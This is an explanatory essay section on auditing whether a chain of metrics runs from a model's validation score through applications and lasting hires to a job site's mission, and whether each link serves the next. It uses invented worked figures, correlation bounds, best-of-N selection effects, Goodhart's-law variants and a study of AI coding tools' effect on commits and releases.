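4. Before seeing any results, write down what would overrule a good result, and who decides. That person's pay should not depend on the metric.

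Suppose a new ranking on the job site raises applications from 80,000 to 86,000 per million visitors. The site's mission is to help people find work they keep. Before the test, the team filled in this table.

| Claim | Who could be harmed | Evidence outside the metric | What overrules the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra applications lead to extra replies | Users who waste time on hopeless applications, and employers who have to read them | Employers' replies | No rise in replies: don't launch |
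| Less qualified users see jobs they could get | Users without a degree | Careers advisers read 200 of their lists from each version, without knowing which is which | Advisers call 10 points more lists unrealistic: don't launch |
| More people are in lasting work | People who leave a steady job for one that ends | A survey of people hired, after six months | 10% fewer lasting jobs per million visitors: restore the old ranking |

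Replies go from 24,000 to 23,700. A guardrail that allowed a 5% fall would let this pass, since the 95% interval runs from about −3% to +0.5%. But at the old rate of 30 replies per 100 applications, the 6,000 extra applications should have produced 1,800 more replies, and they produced none. The advisers call 22% of the old lists unrealistic and 35% of the new ones. Either result is enough to stop the launch, and the advisers' ratings give the engineers a place to start looking for the cause. The site would need the six-month survey only if a revised ranking passed these first two checks. The survey should count lasting jobs per visitor, not the share of hires that last, because the new ranking also changes who gets hired.

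The fourth step needs care when the evidence is an impression, like that of OpenAI's testers. If five testers work separately and each objects to 10% of harmless launches, letting any one of them stop a launch would block 41% of the harmless ones. Requiring two objections would cut this to 8% but let through a real fault that only one tester noticed. A single objection could instead trigger a short investigation with a fixed deadline. Before launching GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and run a few hundred conversations to look for it.

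## Checking the whole chain, with a worked example

A team can test every link in its chain, find each one fairly strong, and still launch a model that sets the mission back, because small mismatches on separate links can all be in the same direction and add up. Testing each link on its own won't reveal this. One launch decision at the job site shows how large the combined error can be. All the job site's figures in this section, including the correlations, are invented.

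The team has 100 candidate changes to its ranking model and will launch one of them. We assume that the training loss serves the validation score well, which leaves three links to check: from the validation score to applications, from applications to lasting hires, and from lasting hires to the mission. Checking the last link requires a number for the mission, which no real team has, so the example assumes a panel that can judge perfectly how much each change helps people find work they keep. The panel's verdicts differ from the count of lasting hires because the panel ignores people who would have found the same job anyway and takes account of people who lose out.

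On each link, the true effects of the candidate changes, without sampling noise, have a correlation of 0.8. This correlation is across candidates, not users. Most teams would be pleased with 0.8, given that the correlation between offline and business gains in Booking.com's 23 comparisons was about −0.1.

### Combining the correlations

Suppose first that each layer affects only the next, and that the relationships are linear. Two changes with the same effect on applications then have the same expected effect on lasting hires, whatever their validation scores. A change whose validation score is one standard deviation above the mean will, on average, be 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on applications, 0.64 on lasting hires and 0.512 on the mission. The end-to-end correlation is the product of the three correlations between adjacent layers, about 0.51.

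Without that assumption, the three correlations determine only a range. Let $V$, $A$ and $H$ be the effects on the validation score, applications and lasting hires, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Split $V$ and $H$ into a part that follows applications and a remainder:

$$V=0.8A+0.6E_V,\qquad H=0.8A+0.6E_H .$$

The remainders also have a standard deviation of 1 and don't correlate with $A$. Their coefficient is 0.6 because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Multiplying out gives

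$$\rho(V,H)=0.64+0.36\,\rho(E_V,E_H).$$

The remainders can't correlate below −1, so the correlation between score and hires is at least $0.64-0.36=0.28$. Two links of 0.8 therefore guarantee a positive correlation. The blog post *when is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that two equal links guarantee a positive correlation only if each is above about 0.71.

The same step adds the mission, $M$. With 0.28 between score and hires and 0.8 between hires and mission, the lowest possible correlation from end to end is

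$$0.8\times0.28-0.6\times0.96=-0.35 ,$$

where 0.96 is $\sqrt{1-0.28^2}$. Three links of 0.8 thus allow a negative result.

The correlation between two lists of effects, treated as vectors, is the cosine of the angle between them. *Correlation Angles and Inner Products* (Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass, 2011) proves that these angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the first and last lists in a chain is at most the sum of the angles between neighboring lists. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36.9°, and the correlation is negative when the angle exceeds 90°.

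| Links of 0.8 | Largest possible angle | Lowest possible correlation | Correlation if each layer affects only the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 73.7° | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 110.6° | −0.35 | 0.51 |

Three equal links guarantee a positive correlation between score and mission only if each angle is below 30°, which means each link's correlation is above 0.87. The bound of −0.35 is also attainable. *The Algebraic Boundary of Graph Elliptopes* (Laurent, Mascarin and Telen, 2026) describes a theorem by Barrett and colleagues that gives exactly which correlations can occur together around a loop. The path from score to applications to hires to mission and back is such a loop, and the theorem allows a correlation of −0.35 between score and mission.

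Two traits are enough to produce it. Suppose candidate changes differ in popularity (how strongly they favour vacancies that many people already apply to) and in fit (how well they match vacancies to each person's skills). The two traits are independent, and each effect is a weighted sum of them.

| Effect on | Weight of popularity | Weight of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 1 | 0 |
| Applications | 0.8 | 0.6 |
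| Lasting hires | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Mission | −0.35 | 0.94 |

The old logs consist mostly of applications to popular vacancies, so the score depends only on popularity. Popularity helps less at each later layer, and it harms the mission because it sends people with few options to compete for jobs that employers would have filled anyway. The effects at each pair of neighbouring layers still correlate at 0.8.

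This is the worst case, and it requires the remainders to line up perfectly. If their directions are random, *when is correlation transitive* shows that the average result is the product of the correlations, so 0.51 is a sensible guess for a team that knows nothing else. But the directions aren't random for product metrics, because teams choose these metrics partly for how quickly they respond. A trait that raises quick responses without helping anyone can therefore influence several layers at once.

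The team can narrow the range by measuring across a layer, from the score directly to lasting hires. If that correlation is 0.64, as the product rule predicts, the end-to-end correlation must be at least 0.05. Any value above 0.6 guarantees a positive end-to-end correlation, provided the last link is still 0.8. Getting enough data is difficult, though. Even without noise in the measured effects, an estimate of 0.64 from 30 launches has a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.81, and a value of 0.36 would allow an end-to-end correlation as low as −0.27.

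### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose the team launches the candidate with the highest validation score. If the candidates are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the effects on all four layers are jointly normal, the launched candidate's expected effect on any later layer, in standard deviations above that layer's mean, is about 2.5 times the layer's correlation with the score.

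To put this in the site's own units, suppose the average candidate changes nothing. One standard deviation among the candidates is 0.01 on the ranking score, 0.2 applications per 100 visitors and 50 lasting hires per million visitors.

| | Current ranking | Expected for the winner if each layer affects only the next | Expected for the winner in the popularity example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
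| Applications per 100 visitors | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Lasting hires per million visitors | 1,200 | 1,280 | 1,235 |
| Mission, in standard deviations | 0 | +1.3 | −0.9 |

The first two rows are the same in both cases, so neither the validation score nor an A/B test on applications can distinguish a good launch from a harmful one. Lasting hires differ, but detecting even the larger rise, from 1,200 to 1,280, would take about 3 million visitors per group. Lasting hires also rise in both cases, so the increase doesn't reveal the harm to the mission at the last link of the chain.

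Searching through more candidates makes both outcomes more extreme. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected effect on the mission is +1.7 in the first case and −1.1 in the second.

A team can often do better by testing fewer candidates on a higher layer. The next table compares three ways of choosing, assuming the tests are large enough that noise is negligible.

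| How the team chooses | Effect on the mission if each layer affects only the next | Effect in the popularity example |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score among 100 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| The most applications among the ten highest scores | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| The most lasting hires among ten candidates picked at random | +1.2 | +1.2 |

Running live tests on the shortlist improves both outcomes. Selecting on lasting hires loses very little in the first case, despite starting from a tenth of the candidates, and removes the danger in the second, but it takes by far the most resources. The second method loses much of its protection when the tests are small. If the application counts were pure noise, the team would in effect be picking one of the ten highest scores at random, with an expected effect of −0.6 in the popularity example.

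### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them to control something. People now cite Goodhart's law for almost any disappointment with a target. This confuses a gain that is smaller than the measure suggested with an actual loss, and the two call for different responses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

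The regressional variant explains why the winner gains 1.3 on the mission rather than 2.5. The winner's score is high partly for reasons that help people and partly for reasons that don't, and choosing the highest score selects for both. The relationship between score and mission still holds, and a wider search still brings a larger gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four variants, treats this one as the easiest to correct, because Bayesian reasoning accounts for it. Here the team only has to multiply its forecast by 0.51.

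Shrinkage can look like a collapse to a team that examines only its winners. Over all the candidates, the correlation between score and mission is 0.51, but among the top tenth by score it is only about 0.24, because their scores are so similar. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general version. They write the measure as the goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$, both normally distributed with mean zero. If $G$ has variance $a$, $\xi$ has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then for a high cut-off $m$

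$$\mathbb E[\,G\mid G+\xi>m\,]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m .$$

The expected goal rises in proportion to the cut-off, even though the correlation between goal and measure among the selected cases falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. The popularity example violates that assumption, and the goal falls as the measure rises. The score and the mission were already negatively correlated before anyone selected on the score, so the example doesn't really show collapse under pressure.

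In the extremal variant, the relationship changes outside the range where the team observed it. Modest improvements in the ranking might help everyone, while a much higher score might come from sending thousands of people to the same ten vacancies. The normal model can't represent this because it extends one straight line indefinitely. It also rules out very large errors. Suppose a bug leaks whether the user applied into the inputs of one of the 100 candidates, raising its score to 0.95. The team will select that candidate, but its expected effect on the mission is zero, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

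El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common such extreme discrepancies are. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form, where large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low. The goal averages 1 over all cases, but with one choice of constants it averages only about 0.01 among cases where the measure exceeds 100. A team that sees an exceptional score should therefore look for a fault before treating the score as a success.

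The causal variant arises when a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that score a language model's answers, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. A one-click "apply" button at the job site could similarly raise applications without making any vacancy more suitable, as the earlier notification did with visits.

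In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure. Employers might notice that the ranking favours remote work and start labelling office jobs as remote. The team can't predict this from the correlation in past data, because employers had no reason to mislabel jobs before the ranking changed.

The regressional variant is the only one that, by its nature, just shrinks the gain. For the other three, discounting the forecast is not enough, because the actual gain may be zero or negative. The team has to limit how far it optimizes the measure, or check a higher layer.

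### A measured case from software development

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains from AI coding tools through several layers of a real production process. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted the tools. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, which made private use of the tools less likely to affect the comparison.

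| Outcome | Cumulative increase after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The commit figure combines the effects of three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

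Demirer and colleagues then examined app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores, measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two. The share of new Apple apps that failed to get ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give, and the data can't separate these explanations. Some apps may also need longer to find users.

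The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so at the start of a busy period. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool without AI. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of agents that work alongside the developer. Timing may explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human work done there, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for that work. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete results, doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 43% if human effort at that next stage stays the same. Even an unlimited increase would raise it by no more than 59%.

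Commits are an input to releases, and the extra ones pile up because the people who review them have no more time. Model selection is different because a validation score isn't an input to anything, and the gain from a higher score shrinks because the team selected on an imperfect measure. The percentages are also average changes rather than correlations, so multiplying them along the chain, as in the job-site calculation, doesn't work.

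The remedies differ too. A software company can speed up review, but faster review won't help a team whose score measures the wrong thing. The job site could have both problems. In the previous section's example, 6,000 extra applications led to no extra replies. The applications might have been unsuitable, or employers might have had no time to read more of them. The team could find out by asking employers to assess a random sample of applications from each version.

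### Auditing a chain

The table lists the checks for a site that launches a new ranking about twice a month. The intervals are rules of thumb, and a team should recheck sooner if its data or users change, or if it starts testing a different kind of change. The last row covers the fault that tests of single links miss.

| Link | Test | Sign of a break | When to recheck | When to measure a higher layer directly |
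|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss to validation score | Compare both on saved models ("Fitting the loss and the decision rule to the validation metric") | The model with the lowest loss doesn't have the best score | At every new loss, model type or dataset | Always, since the score is cheap to compute |
| Validation score to applications | Compare offline gains with A/B test results ("Testing whether a better validation score improves the product") | The score rises over several launches and applications don't | Every ten launches | Before every launch, and for more candidates if one scores far above the rest |
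| Applications to lasting hires | Estimate how true effects move together in past tests ("Choosing the metric that decides experiments"), and keep some tests open ("Checking short-run results against long-run outcomes") | Replies or hires per application fall as applications rise | Every quarter | If the change makes applying easier or adds notifications, or if it would be hard to reverse |
| Lasting hires to the mission | Agree beforehand on claims that could prove false and on who decides ("Judging whether the success metric serves the mission") | Advisers or users report harm while hires rise | Every year, and whenever pay or targets change | If the people at risk are missing from the count of hires |
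| Validation score to lasting hires, across a layer | Correlate the two effects over past launches | The correlation is well below the product of the two links | Every year, once there are about 30 launches with long-run results | If the interval for the correlation includes values low enough to allow harm to the mission |
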